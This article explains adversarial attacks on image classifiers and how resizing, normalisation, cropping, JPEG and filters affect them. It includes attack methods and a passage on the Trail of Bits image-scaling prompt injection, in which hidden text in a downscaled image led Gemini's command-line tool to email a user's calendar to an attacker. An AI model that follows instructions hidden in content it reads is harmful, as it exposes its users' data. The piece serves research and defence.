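# Adversarial Examples in Practice: The Real-World Risk and What Image Preprocessing Can Do About It

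## Adversarial examples and the path of an image into a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, while a person would still judge the input correctly. The best-known cases are pictures. For example, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a washing machine. People still see a washing machine, but an image classifier (a model that assigns a label to a picture) returns a different label, often with high confidence. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date early instances to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that adversarial examples could fool spam filters. They date the first effective methods against neural networks to 2013.

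Products now use image models to check faces, read road signs, screen uploads and operate computers. How likely are adversarial attacks on these products, and how much harm would they do? Can preprocessing stop them? Preprocessing here means every operation a system performs on an image after receiving it and before passing it to the model.

Published results conflict on what preprocessing can do about adversarial examples. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack on models that look at a screenshot and output the coordinates of a mouse click. Ordinary JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the share of successful attacks on one such model from about 75% to below 21%. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for two small classifiers common in cameras and other low-power devices. Preprocessing disturbed their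 outputs on ordinary images but left their outputs on attacked images largely unchanged. Both results can be true, but explaining why requires knowing what the attacker computed and where along the image's path the attack entered.

### The definition

Write an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel, and let y be its correct label and f the classifier. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of the same length. The result is an adversarial example if

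f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the list, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. Digital images usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps. Some researchers instead measure δ by its Euclidean length (the ℓ₂ norm), which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone.

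*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of a "wrong" answer: it differs from the model's own earlier answer, from the true label of the altered image, or from the true label of the original. For an accurate model and a small δ, these meanings nearly coincide. They diverge when the change is large enough to alter what the picture shows, which the budget is meant to prevent. The budget is a crude substitute for human judgement, but anyone can compute it.

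### Why many tiny changes add up

In an example simple enough to check by hand, a classifier takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each of the 10,000 values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "seven" and a negative total means "three". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture of a seven scores +2.

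The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens pixels with negative weights, each by the full amount. (This assumes that no pixel is already close to black or white.) Each change lowers the score by only 0.031 × 0.01, or roughly 0.0003, but all 10,000 changes together lower it by 3.1. The image of the seven now scores −1.1, so the classifier returns "three".

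Random noise of the same strength does almost no damage because its effects on the score mostly cancel. The typical shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so here it is about 0.03, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. The attacker's shift is also smaller in a smaller image. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000 and the same weights, the attacker could move the score by only 0.03.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalized this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε can move the score by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with n while the change to each pixel stays the same. When they tested this on a real linear classifier of handwritten threes and sevens, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed a large change to each pixel, a quarter of the full brightness range, but the digits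 are nearly pure black and white and people could still read them.

Goodfellow and his co-authors also proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models, but this explanation has held up less well. It assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in a region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the network was markedly less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The dependence on size does seem to carry over to deep networks. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same images at increasing resolutions, the smallest distortion that achieved a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. They leave the cause open. Several theorems derive adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional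 spaces, but they assume that each class of images spreads smoothly through the space of possible pictures, and the measurements showed real classes occupying ever smaller parts of it. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models and a useful intuition for deep ones.

### Computing the perturbation

In a deep network no fixed list of weights tells the attacker which way to push each pixel. The gradient supplies that information. Training already relies on a loss L, a number that is large when the model's answer is bad, and the gradient of L with respect to the image states how fast the loss would rise if each pixel grew a little brighter. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the signs and takes one full-sized step:

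x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

For a linear classifier this is the best possible attack within the budget. For a deep network the gradient holds only near the starting point, and a full step may overshoot. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. If a pixel has strayed outside the budget, they move it back to the edge, an operation known as projection, written Π:

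xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

With a budget of eight brightness levels and a step α of one level, ten steps are enough to reach the limit and still adjust the perturbation. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks one particular wrong label by lowering the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the true one.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this procedure, projected gradient descent, the standard test (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017). To check whether a different starting point would lead to a much higher loss, they restarted the attack on several images from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has good experimental support, but it covers only the model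 itself, with no processing of the image beforehand.

### What the attacker has to know

Computing a gradient requires the model's internal parameters. An attacker who has those and knows about any defences can mount a white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues call this level of knowledge a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing the worst case. The assumption is more realistic when a company builds its product on a model that anyone can download.

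An attacker who lacks the model's parameters can still send images to the system and learn from the replies. If the replies include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and observing how the scores change. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary between labels. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image so heavily altered that the model already misclassifies it, then reduces the alteration step by step, keeping only the versions that the model still misclassifies. The paper applied the attack to two commercial models from Clarifai. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per image, which takes the attacker little effort but may be noticeable to an operator who keeps logs.

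A transfer attack can work without any queries to the target model. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model that they hold and hopes that the target makes the same mistake. Models trained separately often share mistakes. The attacker needs a surrogate that resembles the target and a fair guess at how the image is processed before it reaches the target.

### From the camera to the action

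A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels that somebody uploads to a service changes several times before a model receives it. The phone's sensor turns light into numbers, with some noise. The phone saves the picture as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail to save space, and the service may compress it again. The picture is then resized, because many classifiers accept only one size. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) gives 224 by 224 pixels as the requirement of two widely used networks, VGG19 and ResNet. A typical pipeline shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels, so that each new pixel replaces a patch of about 12 by 12 old ones, and then crops the central square of 224 by 224. This reduces the image from 12 million pixels to about 50,000. The software then normalises the image by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour value and dividing by a fixed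 standard deviation, so that a red value of 0.50 might become 0.07. The model takes this image and returns scores, and the rest of the product turns those scores into an action, such as unlocking a door, hiding a post or doing nothing.

If t stands for all the steps before the model, the system computes f(t(x)), and the perturbation that reaches the model is t(x + δ) − t(x), which may look quite different from δ. Most research on query attacks ignored this difference. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single preprocessing step in front of a classifier made leading query attacks up to seven times less effective. Many of the attacker's trial changes vanished in the resizing or cropping, so the replies carried no information. They also found that an attacker who knows the preprocessing can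 be much more effective, so the protection depends on the attacker not knowing it.

The preprocessing steps differ from product to product. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) worked out how two older commercial vision-language models (models that take images and text together), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, resize their inputs, and found very different procedures. Face recognition adds more stages. The software finds the face, crops it, aligns it using landmarks such as the eyes, and compares the result with a stored face. It accepts a match only if the similarity score is above a threshold. According to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), earlier studies reused thresholds without reporting how often those thresholds accept the wrong person on the pipeline being tested. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret if it was measured against a threshold that no operator would choose.

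### Where the attacker gets in

Most laboratory attacks change the model's input values after preprocessing is complete. In practice, few outsiders can do this. They would need to run the model on their own device or break into the server, and an intruder on the server could often change the output directly.

A person who uploads a file controls x + δ exactly, but the model receives t(x + δ). Someone who places an object in front of a camera, such as a printed poster or stickers on a road sign, has less control. Distance, angle, light, focus and the sensor all affect the pixels the camera records, and their effects vary from one moment to the next.

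Attackers outside the laboratory can also make visible changes, which the formal definition rules out. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attacker would need a change too small to notice. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade automatic copyright detection. Viewers will put up with odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight, so the pirate has no reason to stay within a limit of eight brightness levels. Gilmer and colleagues called the small-perturbation setting a toy game and preferred a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) likewise treats such games as tools for basic research and not as models of real security. The freedom to make visible changes increases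 the real-world risk, but attackers also have less control over pixels than the formula assumes, which reduces it.

### Photographs of printed images

For a few years it was unclear whether adversarial examples could survive being photographed. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) showed that they could, using an office printer and a phone. They computed perturbations against Inception v3, a leading classifier at the time, with full access to its parameters. They printed the altered images beside the originals, photographed the pages by hand in normal indoor light, automatically cropped each picture out of the photograph, and ran the classifier on the crops. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images, or slightly fewer when crops failed. The results below are for a perturbation budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255.

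| Attack | Correct on altered files | Correct on photographs of altered images | Correct on photographs of originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The one-step attack worked almost as well after the images were printed and photographed. The most refined attack, which had fooled the model on 99% of the digital files, became much less effective. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find subtle patterns that depend on exact pixel values, and that printing and photographing destroy these patterns. Keeping only images whose altered files had fooled the model with high confidence did not help those attacks either. The model's accuracy on these photographs under the repeated-step attack was 60.0%, higher than for random images.

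That finding bears on the dispute over preprocessing. *Preprocessing Failure* tested the one-step method and argued that, since this is the weakest attack, any stronger one would do more damage. That reasoning is sound if the attacker knows about the preprocessing, but the photograph results suggest the opposite if the attacker doesn't, because the attack that was strongest when images were fed directly to the model was also the most easily disrupted when they were photographed. Some of the disagreement between published tests may simply come from which attack the testers picked.

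Kurakin and colleagues also showed that adversarial images computed on one model and then printed could fool a phone app running another. They did not model the camera, so they regarded their figures as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. However, they held the phone nearly square to the page, and the model is now a decade old. The experiment established that physical attacks are possible, but its results cannot be used to estimate how likely one is today.

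### What the numbers measure

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still gets right under a stated attack. Strictly, it should cover every perturbation within the budget, but *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing this exactly is generally intractable. Testers therefore run the best attack they have, and the result is an upper bound because a better attack can only lower it. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wants.

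An example shows how robust accuracy relates to attack success rate. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an attack budget of 4/255. One of them, a hardened Swin-B network, classified 791 images correctly without an attack, 556 under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, and 531 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Its robust accuracy is therefore 53.1%, though the gradient attack alone would have suggested 55.6%. Of the 469 images that the network got wrong under AutoAttack, it had already misclassified 209 without an attack. The attack caused the other 260 errors, a success rate of 33% on the 791 images that the network could classify correctly.

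Defences also make models less accurate on ordinary images, so a product that uses them loses accuracy even when nobody is attacking it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models hardened by adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. On ImageNet, the 30 hardened models averaged 73.1% accuracy on ordinary images, 17.9 points below the best undefended model but only 8.5 points below undefended models of the same design. Preprocessing can also reduce accuracy. In the *MissClick* tests, JPEG compression lowered accuracy on ordinary images by five points on one model and by less than one on the other.

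These figures mean little without the threat model, which describes what the attacker wanted, knew and could change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that every evaluation state it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that control machines, adds that success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly. An attack that works 90% of the time but requires full control of the pixels may be less dangerous than one that works 10% of the time using only a poster.

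A wrong label causes harm only through what a system or its users do with it. Kurakin and colleagues noted that many ImageNet errors merely confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Even labelling a dog as an aeroplane does little harm in a photo album, but a face-matching error at a border gate can be serious unless an officer also checks the traveller. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by the extent of a threat and the severity of its outcome. Both depend on the system around the model, including whether it averages over several frames, asks for confirmation, or lets someone undo the result. The measure closest to harm is system-level success, in which an attack changes what the whole product does, but the literature reports it much less often than success against a model. An attack that fools the model is most likely to achieve system-level success when the system acts on the model's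 output without any check. For example, if a model operating a computer outputs the wrong coordinate, it clicks in the wrong place, which could send a payment.

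## Normalisation, resizing and cropping

Almost every image classifier receives images that have been routinely normalised, resized and cropped. Developers use these steps to make images fit the model, not to stop attacks. Normalisation leaves a perturbation intact. Resizing and cropping discard part of the image and can remove part of the attack with it, but how much they remove depends on whether the attacker planned for them. Resizing can also let an attacker swap one picture for another.

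### Input normalisation

If μ is the fixed mean for a colour channel and σ the fixed standard deviation, normalising an adversarial image gives

(x + δ − μ)/σ = (x − μ)/σ + δ/σ.

Normalising an image x with an added perturbation δ gives the normalised clean image plus δ/σ. ImageNet classifiers commonly use σ = 0.229 for red, so a perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.137 in normalised units. Every other contrast in that channel grows by the same factor. Normalisation is also invertible, so multiplying by σ and adding μ recovers the original input exactly, including the perturbation. An attacker with access to the model treats normalisation as one more layer of the network. Dividing by a positive constant never changes the sign of a gradient, so the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel in the same direction as before.

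Normalisation can cause errors when researchers measure attacks. If a tester enters ε = 8/255 into attack software but runs it on normalised images, the attack may change real brightness by only 0.031 × 0.229, or 0.007, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The attack then has under a quarter of its stated strength, and the model looks far more robust than it is.

The limits on valid pixel values need converting as well. With a mean of 0.485 for red, black becomes −2.12 and white becomes 2.25. Software that still clips values to the range from 0 to 1 would force every pixel into a band between medium and light intensity, and the model might fail because the picture is ruined rather than because of the attack. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which tests classifiers on images made from financial data, avoids both errors by defining the budget on the raw image, then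 converting it and the clipping limits into normalised units.

Published figures need the same check. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers of small photographs with ε = 0.03, which looks like the usual 8/255. However, their pixel values ran from −2 to 2 rather than 0 to 1, so the true budget was about 2/255. Their ImageNet budget of 0.01 was less than one brightness step. The units do not matter for comparing networks under the same attack, which was their aim, but their accuracies should not be compared with results measured at 8/255.

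Even with correct units, a shared budget does not test all models equally. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of hardened models, applies 4/255 to every ImageNet classifier but lets each use its own resolution and cropping. It treats these as design choices, like the architecture, and notes that the attacker's options are therefore not fully comparable across models.

### Batch normalisation

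Batch normalisation, unlike input normalisation, takes place inside the network, between layers. During training, it takes each neuron's outputs over a batch of images, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a scale and shift that the network learns. This usually makes training faster and more stable. It also affects what the network learns, so it can change how vulnerable the trained network is to adversarial examples.

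Galloway and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalisation. On four pairs of downloadable ImageNet models, it raised accuracy on ordinary images by about one point and lowered accuracy under projected gradient descent by 8.5 to 11 points. To check whether it merely made gradients easier for the attacker to use, they computed perturbations on one network and tried them on another. The networks without batch normalisation were again more robust.

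Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same tendency with the related techniques of layer, instance and group normalisation. They suggest that all of these techniques help a network learn patterns that predict the label well in ordinary photographs but can be reversed by a tiny change. In support, they report that networks without batch normalisation struggled to learn from a dataset containing mainly such patterns.

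Batch normalisation does affect robustness, but it does not determine whether an ordinary network is safe. Every ImageNet network that Benz and colleagues tested fell below 3% accuracy under attacks with a budget of just 1/255, whether or not it used batch normalisation.

Normalisation matters more in adversarial training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, trained ImageNet networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images. The table lists their result with the two earlier ones. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary images, then accuracy under attack. The attacks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

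| Test on ImageNet | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues: VGG-16, correct label among the top five | 90.4% / 32.8% | 91.5% / 22.0% |
| Benz and colleagues: ResNet-50, small Euclidean budget | 71.6% / 28.0% | 76.5% / 19.5% |
| Wang and colleagues: ResNet-50, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 74.1% / 23.6% | 59.3% / 13.6% |

Wang and colleagues attribute their gain to the mixture of clean and adversarial images. The two kinds produce different averages inside the network, so one shared mean and standard deviation fits neither. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) had already found that robustness improved if training left out the clean images or gave each kind its own batch normalisation. Benz and colleagues saw only a limited effect under adversarial training on small photographs, so the large gain may not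 carry over to every training method.

Removing the layers is not enough by itself, either. Wang and colleagues used a network design that rescales the weights to keep training stable. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) tried removal alone, which increased robustness but made the networks less accurate and harder to train. An operator who can only process incoming images cannot make this change, because it is up to whoever trains the model.

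### Resizing

Many different large images shrink to the same small one. Going from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 224 by 224 reduces 1,048,576 values per colour channel to 50,176. Common methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. If M is the table of weights, x the large image and δ the perturbation added to it, the small image without the perturbation is Mx and the perturbation that reaches the model is Mδ. Any perturbation for which Mδ = 0 disappears. In this example, at least 95% of the independent ways to change the large image have no effect on the small one.

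The scaling method determines which of the attacker's changes vanish. For example, suppose software shrinks a row of eight pixels, all with brightness 100, to two, so that each new pixel replaces a block of four. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each block, here the second. Linear interpolation, in its simplest form, averages the middle two. Area scaling averages all four. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. The table shows how four different changes to a block affect the new pixel.

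| Change to the four old pixels | Nearest neighbour | Simple linear | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8, +8, +8, +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, +8, 0, 0 | +8 | +4 | +2 |
| +8, 0, 0, +8 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

A uniform change survives every scaling method at full strength. Averaging cancels out the alternating pattern, but nearest-neighbour scaling turns it into a uniform darkening. Both new pixels have a value of 92, although the pattern did not change the average brightness of the row. This effect is called aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the new grid reappears as a coarser one that was not in the original picture. Anti-aliasing prevents it by averaging over the whole block before reducing the number of pixels.

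Averaging does not reduce the attacker's maximum effect, though. An attacker who knows the final size can compute a perturbation for the small image and repeat each value across the matching block. In this example, the perturbation passes through area scaling undiminished, and no pixel exceeds the budget. Raising one new pixel by 8 requires raising one old pixel by 8 under nearest-neighbour scaling, two under simple linear interpolation and four under area scaling, which gives perturbations with Euclidean lengths of 8, 11.3 and 16. Resizing therefore removes much of an attack that ignores it, but at most forces an attacker who plans for it to alter more pixels.

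### Cropping, and resizing at random

Cropping a 256 by 256 image to its central 224 by 224 pixels removes 23% of the pixels, along with any perturbation on them, and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker who knows about the crop can therefore perturb only the pixels that remain.

Slightly moving or rescaling an image can weaken an attack more than deleting part of the perturbation, because many perturbations depend on how the pixels line up with the network's internal grid. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built a defence on this in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. Their software resized each 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position inside a black frame of 331 by 331, which gave 12,528 possible arrangements. On images that the networks had all classified correctly, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7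 percentage points.

The defence appeared very effective against attackers who did not know about it. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small perturbation over many iterations, had cut the accuracy of the Inception-v3 network to 0%. Adding the random preprocessing steps raised it to 96.9%. Just enlarging the image from 330 to 331 pixels raised accuracy under this attack from 2.6% to 97.8%. The defence helped much less against the one-step gradient attack, raising accuracy from 33.0% to 52.4% at a budget of 10 brightness levels.

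Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same contrast in their printed photographs. Xie and colleagues think repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to one exact network. The attack's aim probably contributes too, because a search for the smallest successful change tends to stop just past the boundary between two labels, where a slight disturbance can push the image back.

Xie and colleagues then let the attacker prepare for 21 of the arrangements at once. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack dropped to 62.9%, and the defence now made almost no difference against the one-step attack. They thought it computationally impossible to prepare for all 12,528 arrangements, but an attacker can average over a random sample instead. Combined with an adversarially trained network, their method came second among 107 defences in a 2017 competition. By 2022, however, Sitawarin and colleagues described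 preprocessing defences in general as largely ineffective against attackers with full knowledge.

### Query attacks through unknown preprocessing

Most outsiders lack full knowledge of the system and may not know how it resizes its input. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much this hinders attacks on an ImageNet classifier. They gave each attack 5,000 queries per image and recorded the average Euclidean length of the smallest successful perturbation it found. A longer perturbation means a weaker attack. These are the results for HopSkipJump, a query attack that needs only labels, when any wrong label counted as success.

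| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |

In the informed attack, the attacker first shrinks the image to the size the system uses and attacks the small version. They then compute the smallest change to the large original that makes it shrink to the same result. This removes practically all of the length that preprocessing adds to the perturbation for cropping and nearest-neighbour scaling, about 95% for bicubic scaling and about 89% for bilinear. Some added length remains for bicubic and bilinear scaling because they average several original pixels, so the attacker has to change several pixels to alter one in the resized image.

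The sevenfold loss of effectiveness in Sitawarin and colleagues' summary matches an attack at its default settings. After they tuned the attack, the loss under nearest-neighbour scaling was 4.6-fold, and even this figure partly reflects image size. An image 1024 pixels wide is 4.57 times as wide as one of 224, so the same typical change per pixel gives the perturbation 4.57 times the Euclidean length. The attacker who ignored the resizing therefore changed each pixel about as much as an attacker who faced none, but changed 21 times as many pixels, most of which the scaling discarded. Under bilinear scaling, the typical change per pixel rose by about half. Judged by how visible the changes are to a person, the protection would be less impressive than the table suggests.

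Because the number of queries was fixed, these results do not show how many times more queries an attacker needs without knowing the preprocessing. In a further test, Sitawarin and colleagues varied the number from 500 to 50,000, using an attack that sought a particular wrong label. The perturbations stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attack never matched the informed one.

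Finding out the preprocessing took far fewer queries. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one brightness step in one pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any disturbance will change the label of at least one of them. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and alters both images in a way that would have no effect if the guess were right. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably correct.

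On models that anyone could query through the Hugging Face website, an attacker needed 632 queries on average to identify the resizing when considering every size from 200 to 800 pixels, and about 49 when trying only common settings. The attacker only has to do this once and can then attack any number of images. The method works only if the true operation is among the guesses, so an unusual one would be harder to find.

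Real pipelines combine several steps, and informed attackers recovered less of their strength against such a combination. One test used images shrunk from 1024 to 256 pixels, cropped to 224 and rounded to the usual 256 brightness levels. To produce a particular label, an attacker needed an average perturbation of 122.4 without knowing these steps, 97.9 when knowing them, and 19.1 when there was no preprocessing. Informed attacks can therefore regain their full strength against some single operations, but they did not against this fairly ordinary sequence. Better attacks may close the gap, so an operator should not rely on it.

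### Image-scaling attacks

Resizing hinders the attacker in all these cases, but it can also make an attack possible. *Decamouflage* (2020) describes a 2019 attack by Xiao and colleagues in which a picture that looks like a sheep to a person turns into a wolf when software shrinks it. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) states that, for such an attack to succeed, the altered image must look like the original at full size and like the attacker's target once shrunk.

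Both are possible because many scaling methods give some pixels far more weight than others. When an image is reduced from 1024 to 224 pixels a side, nearest-neighbour scaling uses only 4.8% of the pixels, and bilinear scaling without anti-aliasing uses at most 19%. A person looking at the original therefore sees mostly pixels that the software ignores. The attacker may be able to change the pixels that matter by much more than 8/255 without a person noticing, because they are scattered among unaltered ones.

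The model receives a picture of a wolf and correctly classifies it as a wolf. The attack would therefore succeed even against a network immune to adversarial examples, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* points out. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the model.

For several years, this work mainly concerned classifiers with a fixed input size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, extended it to commercial assistants. The company's researchers prepared images containing written instructions that became legible only when the images were shrunk. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows commands hidden in material it was only supposed to read. In the main demonstration, a user gave such an image to Google's Gemini command-line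 tool. The model followed the hidden instructions and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address.

The demonstration achieved system-level success, but it relied on a configuration that let the model use the Zapier automation service without asking the user. Trail of Bits also got scaling attacks to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. It did not report success rates, and the products may have changed since August 2025.

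The researchers first had to identify each product's scaling method, using test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles. Popular software libraries implement methods of the same name with different anti-aliasing and alignment, so an image made for one product may fail on another. These differences slow an attacker down, but Trail of Bits overcame them on every product named above.

### Defences against scaling attacks

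The most direct defence is to use area scaling or anti-aliasing, so that every original pixel affects the resized image. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that anti-aliasing completely removed the attack it studied but reduced performance by a couple of percent. It also reports that only some popular machine-learning platforms were vulnerable by default. In the row of pixels, when all four old pixels have equal weight, the attacker cannot change the new one much without changing the block's average brightness, which a person would notice.

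Software can also detect these attacks by shrinking an uploaded image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. An ordinary photograph becomes blurred but stays recognisable, while the sheep image turns into a wolf. An attacker can make detection harder by embedding the target only partly, so that less of it shows.

Neither defence protects the model behind the scaler from ordinary adversarial examples, and an attacker can exploit weaknesses in the scaler and the model together. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* did this with a query attack that accounted for the scaling, any scaling defence and the classifier. Most existing scaling defences did not stop it. Anti-aliasing does stop an attacker from replacing the whole picture, but a smooth perturbation that only causes a wrong label can still pass through.

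Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploads and avoid shrinking images at all, rather than search for the safest scaling method. The model then receives the same image that the user uploaded, but a service that accepts phone photographs would have to reject many of them or ask users to shrink them first. Where a product must resize, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the exact image that the model will receive. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original, so users could not see the hidden text.

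A preview helps only if someone looks at it, and an automated pipeline may have nobody to look. Trail of Bits therefore puts most weight on limiting what a deceived model can do. It recommends that text inside an image never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. The company reports no test of this rule, but the rule seems to apply to its own demonstration, where the calendar data left the user's account because the software approved the model's request automatically.

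## JPEG compression, blurring and other simple filters

Cameras and web services save most photographs as JPEG files, so many perturbations undergo JPEG compression even where nobody planned a defence. Since 2016, researchers have also tested JPEG and other standard image filters as deliberate defences, because they require almost no computation and work with any model. Each filter removes a certain kind of detail from all images, including ordinary ones, and weakens an attack only if the perturbation consists mainly of that kind of detail.

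### How JPEG works

JPEG software first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Most software then reduces the resolution of the two colour channels, because people see fine colour detail poorly.

The standard itself, *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, defines the next steps. The encoder splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which expresses the 64 pixel values as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns. The patterns range from a uniform tone to a fine chequerboard, and a number called a coefficient gives the amount of each. The encoder divides every coefficient by a fixed number, the quantisation step, and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the image, the decoder multiplies each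 whole number by the quantisation step and converts the resulting coefficients back into pixels.

Suppose one coefficient is 37 and its quantisation step is 16. The encoder computes 37/16 = 2.31 and stores 2, which the decoder turns into 32. If an attacker raises the coefficient to 39, the encoder computes 2.44 and still stores 2, so the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 41, the encoder computes 2.56 and stores 3. The decoder turns this into 48, so the attacker's change of 4 becomes a change of 16.

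The JPEG standard leaves the choice of step sizes to the software. Its example table has a step of 16 for the uniform tone and 61 for the finest vertical stripes, because people barely notice errors in fine patterns. The "quality" setting scales these steps. In the widely used libjpeg software, quality 50 keeps the example table, 75 halves every step and 25 doubles it.

### What survives the rounding

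Rounding can erase a small change to a coefficient or enlarge it. If a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of 16, a shift of 2 has a one in eight chance of crossing a rounding boundary and becoming a shift of 16. Otherwise it disappears, so the average shift is still 2. But coefficients for fine detail are close to zero in most photographs. With a step of 61, every value from −30 to 30 becomes 0, so a faint, fine-grained perturbation usually vanishes.

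How much of the change JPEG removes also depends on the attacker's budget. In a greyscale block, a noise-like pattern that changes all 64 pixels by one brightness level shifts each coefficient by about 1. The smallest step at quality 75 is 5, so most of these shifts disappear. With a budget of 8/255, the typical shift is about 8, enough to alter many of the coarser coefficients. If the attacker instead brightens all 64 pixels by 8 levels, the whole change goes into the coefficient for the uniform tone. That coefficient rises by 64, exactly eight steps at quality 75, so the change survives compression intact.

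### Blur, median filters, noise and coarser brightness

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. As in area scaling, this cancels out alternating patterns and keeps smooth ones, but it also removes the picture's own texture and sharp edges.

A median filter uses the middle value of the neighbourhood instead of the average. If a single pixel of brightness 255 sits in a row of pixels at 100, a three-pixel average turns it into three pixels at 152, whereas a three-pixel median restores 100 everywhere. Median filters remove isolated extreme pixels and preserve edges. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) found them particularly effective against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. In a follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a 2-by-2-pixel window was almost always the best filter against the Carlini–Wagner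 attack in preliminary tests. The paper attributes this partly to the attack's search for the smallest successful change, which probably also made the attack vulnerable to random resizing.

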